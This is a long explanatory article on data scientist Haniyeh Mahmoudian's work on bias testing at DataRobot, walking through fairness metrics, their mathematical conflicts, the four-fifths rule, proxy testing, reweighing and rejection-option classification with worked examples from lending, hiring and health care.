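# Haniyeh Mahmoudian on measuring and mitigating bias in machine learning models

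## Mahmoudian's role and the basic terms of bias testing

Machine learning models help lenders decide whom to lend to and employers decide whom to interview. They learn patterns from past records, so their predictions can favor men over women, or one ethnic group over another, without anyone intending it. Bias testing means measuring these differences, and bias mitigation means trying to reduce them. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an astrophysicist who became a data scientist, worked on both at DataRobot, a Boston company whose software builds predictive models automatically. She started the company's bias and fairness testing feature, wrote part of its code, and in 2021 became the company's first Global AI Ethicist. She holds that the right measure of fairness depends on what the model is for and whom its mistakes hurt, and that bias must be checked for at every stage, from the data to the model in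 daily use.

### Career and committee seat

According to *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, a profile in the online business directory The Org, Mahmoudian studied physics at Sharif University of Technology. She later earned a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics at the University of Bonn. She then worked as a data scientist at ACI Worldwide and at Oracle, where she already focused on fairness in machine learning, and joined DataRobot in June 2019. Her jobs there included customer-facing data scientist and researcher.

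DataRobot launched Bias and Fairness Testing on December 15, 2020. According to TechTarget's *DataRobot releases new feature to detect AI bias*, Amazon's cloud business had already released a comparable tool, SageMaker Clarify, earlier that month, and IBM had released Watson OpenScale two years before. On April 21, 2021, DataRobot announced Mahmoudian's appointment as Global AI Ethicist, a new role leading an Applied AI Ethics Team. In July 2021, the technology news site VentureBeat gave her its Women in AI award for responsibility and ethics. By March 2023, she worked in the office of DataRobot's chief technology officer on how to build ethics into the product, according to the University of Portland's *Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D*, a conference speaker page.

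On April 14, 2022, the US Department of Commerce appointed Mahmoudian as one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which provides the committee's management support, lists her in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* alongside people from Google, IBM, Anthropic and several universities. In January 2025 the committee gave her term as April 2022 to April 2025 (National AI Advisory Committee, 2025). She co-chaired its working group on AI futures with Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University. A different working group handled rights, trust and safety, so the committee's papers on civil rights are weak evidence of what Mahmoudian thinks about bias.

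Her position as of December 2026 is unclear. The Org dates her departure from DataRobot to September 2024, but an undated company biography, DataRobot's *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, still lists her as Global AI Ethicist, as did the committee's membership list in January 2025. She has probably left, since staff pages and membership lists easily fall out of date, but one directory entry is weak evidence. Her committee term has nominally expired. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated on July 22, 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, and people must write in for the names of current members. There is no public sign that she was reappointed.

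### What she built

In a July 2021 interview, VentureBeat (2021) credited Mahmoudian with the DataRobot platform's code for statistical parity and the plain-language explanations that accompany the test results. Statistical parity, which DataRobot usually calls proportional parity, checks whether different groups receive the favorable prediction at equal rates.

The interviewer gave her this credit in a question, and Mahmoudian did not correct it in her answer. Her employer's descriptions are broader and vaguer. When she won the award, DataRobot (2021) wrote of her "pivotal role" in implementing bias testing and mitigation, and in its biography of her it wrote that she "initiated" the feature. In *DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D* (2023), an episode of the podcast How AI Happens, she also discussed what she had found missing from the platform and what she did about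 it.

These accounts are consistent, though most of them go back to Mahmoudian or to people who worked with her. TechTarget's report on the launch quoted DataRobot's head of product, Nenshad Bardoliwalla, and did not mention her, which is ordinary for a product launch and hardly counts against her. Still, it would be a mistake to credit her with the whole tool, because the platform's documentation covers eight fairness metrics and she is specifically credited with code for only one.

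The explanations matter as much as the code for understanding her approach. Mahmoudian told VentureBeat that early in her work on responsible AI she noticed that technical descriptions of a model's behavior were of little use to non-technical people, who needed language they understood. Plain language alone was not enough, because "just telling them 'your model is biased' doesn't solve anything". A manager told only that would not know which group is losing out, by what measure, or where in the data to start looking. So she wanted the software to guide users too, with messages like "Look at the data XYZ. Here is what we found."

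She meant this guidance to direct users to the data behind a particular model's result and, more generally, to help them choose a definition of fairness. There are many definitions, and the one relevant to hiring may be wrong for health care. On the podcast she made the related point that software's features should depend on the needs of the "persona", the kind of person using it.

Her argument is sensible, and she had worked directly with customers. But in the interview she was reporting her own observation, and she cited no test of whether people who read such explanations make better decisions. The method is also limited because the explanation depends on the metric the user chose. If that metric suits the case poorly, a clear explanation will make it easier to act on the wrong answer.

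### Sources for her views

Interviews are the best evidence of what Mahmoudian thinks because they are in her own words, although VentureBeat edited its conversation for brevity and clarity. The podcasts come with notes that mostly paraphrase her. For example, according to the notes to In AI We Trust?'s *Dr. Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot)*, she regards a company's culture as a key element of responsible AI and wants many stakeholders involved in designing a model, but the notes do not include her arguments for either view. Miriam Vogel, president of EqualAI, the organization behind that podcast, chaired the advisory committee on which Mahmoudian sat.

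She shares credit for other material with colleagues. She co-wrote a white paper in 2021, and in March of that year she presented slides to a federal advisory committee with Ted Kwartler, DataRobot's vice president of Trusted AI. She presumably agreed with what went out under her name, but any given sentence may have originated with a colleague.

The product documentation is even further removed from Mahmoudian's own views. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference* is the fullest account of how the tool makes its calculations, but it has no named author, and the company states that the hypothetical examples in it "do not reflect the views of DataRobot". It is good evidence of how the software works, but it is useful as evidence of Mahmoudian's opinions only where she has made the same point elsewhere.

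DataRobot also stood to gain commercially from a bias tool and a respected ethicist to explain it. When it announced Mahmoudian's appointment, DataRobot (2021) said its customers included a third of the Fortune 50, along with large banks, health insurers and federal agencies. In the same announcement, Kwartler attributed the remaining skepticism about AI mostly to worries about bias and a lack of transparency. Kwartler, who praised Mahmoudian in the coverage of the VentureBeat award, was her colleague and one of the people who nominated her.

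When VentureBeat asked Mahmoudian whether responsible AI had become a buzzword, she agreed that it had. She added that companies feared losing customers over a bad headline, and that this fear was leading them to do real work as well as marketing. She was inclined to give them the benefit of the doubt.

The commercial interest matters more for some claims than for others. The formula for a hiring rate is right or wrong regardless of who publishes it, but a claim that the tool has helped customers find and remove bias needs support from someone who does not profit from it.

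### A score and a cutoff

In *Data Ethics*, the slides they presented to the federal committee, Kwartler and Mahmoudian illustrate the basics by following one case from start to finish. An organization is deciding which businesses get a loan backed by the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency for small firms. It collects data on each firm's revenue, industry, number of employees and age. It builds and validates a model, makes it available to applicants through a web application, and then monitors its performance and fairness.

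Before the example, Kwartler and Mahmoudian compared a model with a pocket calculator. A calculator returns 4 every time it is given 2 + 2, while a model returns something more like a 99% probability of 4 and will eventually be wrong. Mahmoudian made the same point later that year, telling Fortune (2021) that "AI is never going to be perfect". She saw this as a reason to assess the risks at every step of building a system and then decide whether mitigation is needed.

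The loan model gives each firm a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a cutoff, and the lender accepts the firms above it and rejects the firms below. If the cutoff is too low, the lender extends too much credit, and if it is too high, the lender misses good opportunities. The model cannot determine the right cutoff, because that depends on how much a bad loan costs the lender compared with a good loan it never made.

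Wherever the cutoff for approving loans is set, some firms will score very close to it. Kwartler and Mahmoudian described two retailers, each with revenue of $5 million. Company A has 22 employees and has existed for 10 months; Company B has 24 employees and has existed for 13 months. If the cutoff is 0.50 and the model scores Company A at 0.49 and Company B at 0.51, only Company B gets a loan, because of a difference of two employees and three months in business.

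Company A has some reason to complain, but DataRobot's tool doesn't address its complaint. DataRobot defines bias as a difference between a model's predictions for different *groups*, and all eight of its metrics compare groups. If the firms just below the line are a representative mix of everyone who applied, the metrics will show no problem, however arbitrary the result feels to Company A's owner. They will detect a problem if, for example, a disproportionate share of the firms below the line are owned by women.

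### Groups, outcomes and errors

To test for that, the user first has to tell the software which groups to compare. A protected feature is a column in the data, such as gender or race, against which the user checks the model's fairness. DataRobot calls each group (each value in that column) a protected class, so men and women are both protected classes. The column has to be categorical, so a user who wants to check for age bias must first sort people into age bands, and where the bands begin and end can affect the result.

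Kwartler and Mahmoudian listed fifteen characteristics that might call for equal treatment. Along with familiar ones, the list includes pregnancy, political opinion, criminal record and trade union activity, and it ends with an ellipsis. Few lenders hold data on most of these, and the software cannot compare groups without that data.

The favorable outcome is the prediction that the person concerned would prefer, which may not be the model's positive class. Many lending models predict default, so the modeler labels "will default" as 1, the positive class, although the applicant would prefer the opposite prediction. DataRobot therefore has the user specify the favorable outcome separately. A user who confuses the two will measure how evenly unfavorable predictions are distributed.

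When a model sorts cases into two classes, the names of its errors also depend on which class the modeler calls positive. If the positive prediction is that a firm will repay, a true positive is a firm that the lender accepts and that repays, and a false positive is one that it accepts and that defaults. A true negative is a rejected firm that would have defaulted, and a false negative is a rejected firm that would have repaid. If the modeler had made default the positive class, the rejected firm that would have repaid would count as a false positive, even though the firm and the decision are the same.

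Invented counts for 100 applicants from one region, in Dalhousie University's *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames*, a teaching page, fit the loan case well:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts** | 40 true positives | 20 false positives |
| **Model rejects** | 10 false negatives | 30 true negatives |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is actually true. Here 40 + 10 = 50 of the 100 firms would repay, so the base rate is 50%. It describes the firms, so moving the model's cutoff doesn't change it. The model accepts 60 firms, so the acceptance rate is 60%.

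The error rates have different denominators, which are easy to mix up. Nuclear TALENT's *Data bias and fairness in machine learning*, a set of course notes, gives the standard definitions. The misclassification rate divides all the mistakes by all the cases, which gives (10 + 20) / 100, or 30%. The false positive rate divides the false positives by the actual negatives, which gives 20 / 50, or 40%. The false negative rate divides the false negatives by the actual positives, which gives 10 / 50, or 20%. The model is therefore wrong about bad risks twice as often as about good ones. A higher cutoff would remove some of the 20 bad loans, and probably some of the 40 good ones too.

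The two errors also affect different people. A false negative denies a sound firm a loan. A false positive costs the lender money and may leave the firm with a debt it cannot repay. When the results are split by a protected feature, each group has its own table and base rate, and the numbers rarely match across groups. Kwartler and Mahmoudian asked the committee which numbers should match, and so whether the model should be fair by representation or by error rate.

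## Choosing between equal representation and equal error rates

Mahmoudian says the choice depends on what the model is for. She told VentureBeat that an employer would probably want a diverse workforce, and so should look for equal representation. In health care, she thought representation mattered less than making sure the model isn't "wrongfully denying access" to patients.

Equal error rates are easy to defend as the goal in health care. If one group is sicker than another, referring the same share of each for treatment will leave more sick people in the sicker group without help. In their 2021 white paper, Mahmoudian and her colleagues used the example of a treatment program to argue for comparing false negative rates, here the share of people needing the program whom the model misses. *FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) cites a case in which a commercial algorithm for picking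 patients for extra care led American health providers to refer Black patients less often than equally ill white patients.

Mahmoudian's reason for choosing equal representation in hiring was diversity. Another reason is that error rates compare predictions with actuals, the real outcomes, and in hiring the actuals are often just managers' earlier decisions. In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan describe a screening program that St George's, a medical school, developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. The program made few mistakes when judged against the panel's decisions, but in copying the panel it reduced the chance of an interview for women and racial minorities.

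DataRobot gives similar advice in its documentation. It recommends fairness by representation to users who control the outcome or are willing to depart from the "ground truth" in their data, and fairness by error to users who want their model to match it equally well for every group.

### The eight metrics

Researchers have proposed 70 or more fairness metrics, but according to the white paper, a handful of them covers most needs. DataRobot's documentation lists eight. A DataRobot blog post lists five, probably because six of the eight come in pairs and each pair is counted as one.

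The table gives each metric's formula and the result from DataRobot's hiring examples, which involve 70 men and 30 women. Being hired is both the favorable outcome and the positive class. TP, FP, TN and FN stand for true and false positives and negatives. The last column shows the lower score divided by the higher one.

| Family | Metric | Score for each group | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
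| Representation | Proportional parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 60/70 = 0.857 | 5/30 = 0.167 | 0.19 |
| Representation | Equal parity | TP + FP | 60 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Representation | Favorable class balance | Average model score of people actually hired | 0.838 | 0.350 | 0.42 |
| Representation | Unfavorable class balance | Average model score of people actually not hired | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.29 |
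| Error | True favorable rate parity | TP / (TP + FN) | 50/60 = 0.833 | 8/20 = 0.400 | 0.48 |
| Error | True unfavorable rate parity | TN / (TN + FP) | 5/10 = 0.500 | 8/10 = 0.800 | 0.63 |
| Error | Favorable predictive value parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 50/55 = 0.909 | 8/10 = 0.800 | 0.88 |
| Error | Unfavorable predictive value parity | TN / (TN + FN) | 5/15 = 0.333 | 8/20 = 0.400 | 0.83 |

DataRobot calls this ratio the fairness value. The software divides each group's score by the highest group's score and compares the result with a fairness threshold, which is 0.8 by default. In the proportional parity example, the model selects 60 of 70 men and 5 of 30 women. The women's fairness value is 0.167 / 0.857, or about 0.19, far below the threshold. The model would have to select at least 21 women to pass.

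Equal parity compares head counts. DataRobot gives the example of European countries that require equal numbers of men and women on corporate boards. Equal parity conflicts with proportional parity whenever the groups differ in size. Hiring 20 men and 20 women from this pool would satisfy equal parity, but 29% of the men and 67% of the women would be hired.

The two class balance metrics don't fit well in the representation family, because they require actual outcomes and compare only people with the same outcome. Smith and colleagues group them with the error rates, which makes more sense.

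DataRobot's four error examples all fit a single set of predictions. At the default threshold, the model fails on both true rates and passes on both predictive values, so a company could get a passing grade by choosing either predictive value as its metric.

The true unfavorable rate can also give a low fairness value to the group that benefits more from the model's mistakes. Of the ten men who were not hired, the model would have hired five, compared with two of the ten women who were not hired. The men therefore get the low fairness value, and a user who assumes that the lowest-scoring group is always the one the model harms would misread this result.

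### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. A model selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group, so its error rates are the same for both.

| | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | Total selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 | 89% |
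| **Group B** | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24 | 67% |

The ratio of selection rates is 24/45, or 0.53, so the model fails proportional parity at the 0.8 threshold. To pass, it would have to select 36 people from group B. Only 20 are qualified, so it would have to select at least 16 of the 80 unqualified people, a false positive rate of at least 20%, or double group A's. The employer could instead cut group A's selections to 30, but would then turn away at least 10 more qualified people.

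Algebra shows that the problem is general. If *p* is a group's base rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the model selects a share *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of the group. When *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, their selection rates differ by (*p*A − *p*B)(*t* − *f*). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model is no better than a lottery at picking qualified people. The 0.8 threshold allows a small difference in selection rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a model with equal error rates can meet the threshold only if *f* is at least half of *t*.

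Precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, also differs in the table. (DataRobot's favorable predictive value is the same thing.) Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the formula, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless precision is perfect, which makes the false positive rate zero for both groups. To match group A's precision in group B while still finding 80% of group B's qualified people, the model would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 10% to 2.5%.

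Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white counterparts to get a high-risk label. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Because the groups reoffended at different rates, making the high-risk label equally accurate for both made some difference in their error rates unavoidable.

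Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
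- Balance for the negative class: people who are negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This result applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying the conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

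Both theorems concern different ways of making a model equally accurate across groups, and neither involves proportional parity. A user who follows Mahmoudian's advice and chooses equal error over equal representation for a medical model therefore still has to choose which measure to equalize. In her example, that is the false negative rate, because the error to avoid is wrongly denying someone access. A hospital can equalize that rate, but the theorems imply that it will usually have to accept a difference somewhere else, perhaps in how many healthy people from each group take up places in the program.

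The term "predictive parity" can also mislead, because Chouldechova uses it for equal precision, while DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness as Dimensions of Trusted AI* uses it for equal overall accuracy.

### How the form of a metric changes the result

Even after choosing the right kind of error, a user can underestimate the disparity between groups by comparing success rates instead of error rates. Suppose a model finds 95% of the patients who need treatment in one group and 90% in another. The ratio of these true positive rates is about 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold. But the model misses 10% of the patients who need treatment in the second group, twice the 5% it misses in the first.

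DataRobot's list of metrics includes the true favorable rate, which counts successes, but no metric that directly compares misses. This is a weakness for the treatment program in the white paper, because when most predictions are correct, a ratio of success rates stays close to 1 almost regardless of how unevenly the failures are divided between groups.

Smith and colleagues used real data from intensive care patients with respiratory failure to train a model to predict who would die within 28 days. Among patients who survived, the model wrongly predicted death for 7% of the women and 3% of the men, a ratio of 2.33. Equivalently, it correctly predicted survival for 93% of the women and 97% of the men, a ratio of 0.96.

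Their software also reports the uncertainty in each comparison. The model's predictions of death were correct 64% of the time for women and 69% for men, a ratio of 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.19. The point estimate passes a 0.8 test, but the interval extends below 0.8, so the model might actually fail. DataRobot uses a cruder safeguard, labeling a group as having insufficient data when it is too small, such as 100 women in a dataset with 10,000 men.

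### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold matches a rule of thumb from American employment regulation. In 1978, four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

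DataRobot's documentation overstates the legal force of the four-fifths rule. Its example is an employer that interviews 80% of men and 40% of women, which it says "violates this law". The rule is a guideline for enforcement agencies, and the statute behind it is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A ratio of 0.5 would be evidence against the employer, who could still defend the procedure. When the agencies published the guidelines, they explained in the Federal Register (1978) that practices with an adverse impact were illegal "unless justified by business necessity". DataRobot's arithmetic is correct, since interviewing 64% of women would raise the ratio to 0.8, but doing so would not guarantee that the employer was within the law.

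Data scientists often make the broader mistake of treating the rule's 0.8 threshold as a general definition of fairness. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source fairness library, states that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law and that using it elsewhere can give companies an unjustified sense of legal safety. DataRobot makes this mistake easy because its default threshold of 0.8 applies to all eight metrics. A hospital that keeps the default will judge its treatment model by a number that regulators chose for job selection.

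The rule's standing in employment has also weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still face claims over unequal outcomes, because the guidelines did not create that liability.

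### Parity as a default, and the case against it

Some practitioners would vary the metric less than Mahmoudian does. *Tailoring bias and fairness measures across use cases*, a chapter in a Packt handbook for practitioners, advises that equal representation is "always desired" when the data contain a protected attribute. This rule fails in Mahmoudian's medical example, where equal treatment rates for unequally sick groups would harm the sicker one.

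Foulds and Pan defend a more careful version. Often nobody knows whether a difference between groups in the data results from unfair treatment. They argue that wrongly removing a legitimate difference harms the advantaged group, which is usually better able to bear it, while wrongly leaving an unfair difference in place harms the disadvantaged group. So when unfairness is at least as likely as not, moving toward parity does less expected harm, provided it reduces accuracy only slightly and no other remedy fits better.

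This is a reasonable argument for jobs and university places, though it is about averages, and the particular applicant who loses a place may not be advantaged. Foulds and Pan also argued that parity was the legally safer choice, because American employers had to justify disparities but not parity. That is less clear now that the Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination.

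Foulds and Pan, whose guidelines are close to Mahmoudian's position, recommend comparing error rates when people are harmed by a model's mistakes and not just by missing out on a favorable outcome. Chouldechova similarly considers proportional parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Critics of parity object that it doesn't measure whether the selected people are qualified. Foulds and Pan quote the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who called any paper adopting it as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". In a textbook passage that Fairlearn reproduces, Hardt and two co-authors imagine a company that selects carefully from one group and carelessly, at the same rate, from another. In the example above, an employer could use the model to select 45 people from group A and pick 45 from group B at random. Proportional parity would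 be perfect, but about 36 of the 45 people from group B would be unqualified, and the employer could later use their poor results as an excuse to reject others like them. Comparing true positive rates would reveal the problem, because the rate would be 80% for group A and about 45% for group B.

A parity test can also wrongly suggest bias. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher share of men than of women to its graduate programs. When researchers looked at the 85 departments separately, they found bias against women in four and against men in six. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. DataRobot addresses this kind of problem with conditional proportional parity, which compares only similar people, such as male and female candidates with the same years of experience. This works if the condition is itself fair. But if women have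 less experience because employers would not hire them, comparing candidates with equal experience hides that bias.

These objections are strong against parity as a universal standard, which Mahmoudian never proposed. They are weaker in hiring, because checking whether the people selected were qualified requires a reliable record of who was qualified, and St George's had no such record. The disagreement is largely about how far to trust recorded outcomes. Medical records also have gaps, since a patient who never saw a doctor has no recorded diagnosis, and a model that misses the illness won't be counted as wrong.

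Her contrast therefore works better if the choice depends on the harm and the records rather than on the industry. A background-check model that wrongly flags applicants as criminals is used in hiring, but the harm comes from its errors, so comparing false positive rates would be the natural test.

### Who chooses the metric

"It depends on the use case" leaves open who decides what the use case requires. In AIhub's *Interview with Frida Hartman* (2025), Hartman, who reviewed the research on bias in AI recruitment tools, complained that there was no way to know which metric to use when, so "anyone can use anything and claim that it's fair". Regulation has not settled the question either. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a paper on a bias-testing toolkit, observes that new rules require bias tests without agreeing on what bias is.

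Hartman somewhat overstates the problem. Mahmoudian's reasoning rules out some choices, and a hospital that reported only equal treatment rates would have a hard time defending that choice. But the reasoning often leaves several metrics to choose from, and DataRobot's hiring example shows that one model can pass two error metrics and fail two others.

According to TechTarget, DataRobot has a guided workflow that helps users choose a metric through questions such as whether the predictions themselves should be balanced. This makes the choice easier for people who don't know the formulas, but the person answering the questions still normally works for the company that wants to use the model.

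According to the summary of her In AI We Trust? interview, Mahmoudian recommends bringing in multiple stakeholders and asking the right questions before anyone designs the model. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* similarly leaves the choice to human judgment and consultation. Mahmoudian's advice on timing is the more useful part, because a company that commits to a metric and a threshold, and writes down its reasons, before it sees any results can't later search for a metric that its model happens to pass. Consultation is harder to rely on, because the company also decides whom to consult, and rejected applicants and untreated patients take part only if someone invites them.

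## Finding and reducing bias before a model is deployed

A fairness metric can reveal that a model favors one group, but it cannot explain why. In their 2021 white paper, Mahmoudian and her colleagues listed five sources of bias, which a hiring model can illustrate:

- Skewed data: the employer recruited mostly from a few universities, so its records say little about anyone else.
- Tainted labels: managers underrated women, and the model learns their ratings as if they were facts.
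- Limited features: the data describe one group less well. Years of unbroken employment, for example, say less about the ability of people who took time off to raise children.
- Small samples: the model sees too few members of a group to learn what success looks like among them.
- Proxies: features such as postal codes reveal a protected feature that the employer has removed.

These problems need different remedies. Collecting more records helps when a group has too few, but if the labels are biased, more records only reinforce the bias the model learns.

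In its documentation, DataRobot calls training data the largest source of bias. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, give more weight to design, counting the algorithm and the goal it optimizes as a separate source of bias because a model trained only for overall accuracy can perform very differently across groups. The health care algorithm that under-referred Black patients had a related flaw, since it used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Ahmad and colleagues explain that American providers spend less on Black patients than on white patients who are similarly ill.

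The model would have been biased even if the cost records had been complete and correct. Cost could count as a tainted label, so the white paper's list covers this problem at least in part. But a company that looks for bias only in its data may clean the records carefully without asking whether it should be predicting cost.

### Testing for proxies

Removing the protected feature often fails to correct bias because other features act as proxies for it. The white paper's test for proxies is to train a second model to predict the protected feature from the remaining ones. If those features predict gender well, the hiring model can still in effect use gender, and the features that contribute most to the prediction are the most likely proxies.

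Accuracy is a poor measure for this test. If 90% of applicants are men, a model that labels everyone a man is right 90% of the time without distinguishing women from men at all. A better measure is how often the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being female than it gives a randomly chosen man. Random guessing would score 50%.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) happened to run the same law school data through two pipelines, one that gave the models each student's race and one that didn't. One type of model predicted bar passage at rates that differed between racial groups by 35.1 percentage points with race included and 34.2 points without it. For another type, the gap was 32.9 points either way.

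That doesn't prove the remaining features were improper, since some may be good predictors of passing the exam. Similarly, the proxy test may show that years of experience helps predict gender, but someone still has to decide whether experience matters enough to the job to keep it in the model.

The test also requires data on the protected feature. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, notes that a company that doesn't know which groups people belong to is less likely to treat them differently by accident, but also less able to detect when it does.

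### From a flagged group to a suspect feature

DataRobot's software looks for causes after it has found a difference between groups. In a walkthrough for DataRobot (2021), Natalie Bucklin, a product manager at the company, used a model that predicts whether an employer will hire an applicant. She marked gender and age bracket (under 40, or 40 and over) as protected features and chose proportional parity as her metric. The software's guided questions can help users choose a metric. Once the software had built its models, a chart showed women in red because their fairness value was below the threshold.

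For age, she then used a tool called Cross-Class Data Disparity, which plots each feature by how much its values differ between two groups and how important it is to the model. A feature that scores high on both may be a source of bias. Here, that feature was the number of internships, since applicants under 40 tended to have more than two and older applicants two or fewer.

This comes close to the guidance Mahmoudian told VentureBeat she wanted. Bucklin was right to write only that internships "might be a reason" for the different hiring recommendations. A user could check by retraining the model without internships and measuring how much the gap narrows and how much accuracy falls. The plot also treats features one at a time, so it can miss several weak proxies that together reveal a person's age, which the white paper's test is better at detecting.

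The software handles only binary predictions, so it can test a model that predicts hiring, but it can test one that predicts salary only if the user turns salary into a yes-or-no question. It also needs protected features to be categorical, which is why Bucklin uses age brackets.

Narla's results show why the software's warning about insufficient data is useful. The test data from COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding these eight people reduced one model's largest gap in error rates between groups from 100 percentage points to 29.6. But the warning doesn't help people in the small groups, whom the model may be treating badly.

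### Reweighing

To reduce bias before training, a company can change the data. During training, it can change the training objective, for example by penalizing the model whenever a second model can infer people's gender from the first model's predictions. After training, it can adjust the model's decisions without changing the model itself.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), changes to the data work with almost any model but offer few guarantees about accuracy. Changes during training typically give the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Adjusting a trained model's decisions avoids the expense of retraining, and it may be the only option for a company that buys its model from a vendor. DataRobot offers reweighing, which is applied before training, and rejection-option classification, which is applied afterward.

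Reweighing makes some training records count more than others. Each record's weight is

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is how common that combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose an employer hired 40 of 70 men and 10 of 30 women:

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
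| **Hired men** | 40 | 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.875 | 35 |
| **Rejected men** | 30 | 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.167 | 35 |
| **Hired women** | 10 | 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5 | 15 |
| **Rejected women** | 20 | 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.75 | 15 |

The original hiring rates were 57% for men and 33% for women. After weighting, both are 50%.

Reweighing equalizes the training data, which doesn't guarantee equal predictions. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain its effect on logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, when group membership is one of the model's features. Reweighing multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, which is the overall odds of the outcome divided by the group's odds. In the hiring example, the overall odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Women's odds are 10 to 20, or 0.5, so the factor for women is 2. For men it is 0.75. A woman's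 score of 0.40 would rise to 0.57, and a man's score of 0.55 would fall to 0.48. With a cutoff of 0.50, the employer would now choose the woman.

Reweighing is a sensible correction if managers had underrated women, but it can do harm if the difference between the groups is real. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each, with accurate labels. In one scenario, 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority had the outcome being predicted, such as an illness. Reweighing raised the minority's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Small groups were harmed most because the overall rate is always closer to the majority's.

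The gap between the two groups' false negative rates shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from the model missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. A hospital that followed Mahmoudian's advice to compare false negative rates could therefore use reweighing, see the gap nearly close, and not notice that the model was missing more sick people unless it also checked each group's rate.

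The opposite can happen if the records undercount a group's illnesses. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which American doctors are less likely to screen for in mothers from racial and ethnic minorities. Reweighing might then partly correct the error. The hospital has to judge how accurate its records are to know which case applies.

### Rejection-option classification

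Rejection-option classification changes a finished model's decisions only in a zone around the cutoff, where the model is least certain. Inside the zone, members of the disadvantaged group get the favorable outcome and members of the advantaged group get the unfavorable one. With a cutoff of 0.50 and a zone from 0.40 to 0.60, a lender would approve a woman who scored 0.42 and reject a man who scored 0.58. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on mitigation methods, the method works with any model that produces probabilities, and the zone's width is whatever best satisfies the chosen fairness measure.

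In effect, women get a cutoff of 0.40 and men a cutoff of 0.60, which raises a legal problem. American law distinguishes disparate impact, where a neutral rule produces unequal outcomes, from disparate treatment, where someone treats people differently because of their group. Feldman and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* that using group membership to determine an outcome may be disparate treatment, although much depends on who brings a case. *Conscientious Classification* warns more bluntly of "a tremendous risk of liability" when a system includes a protected attribute.

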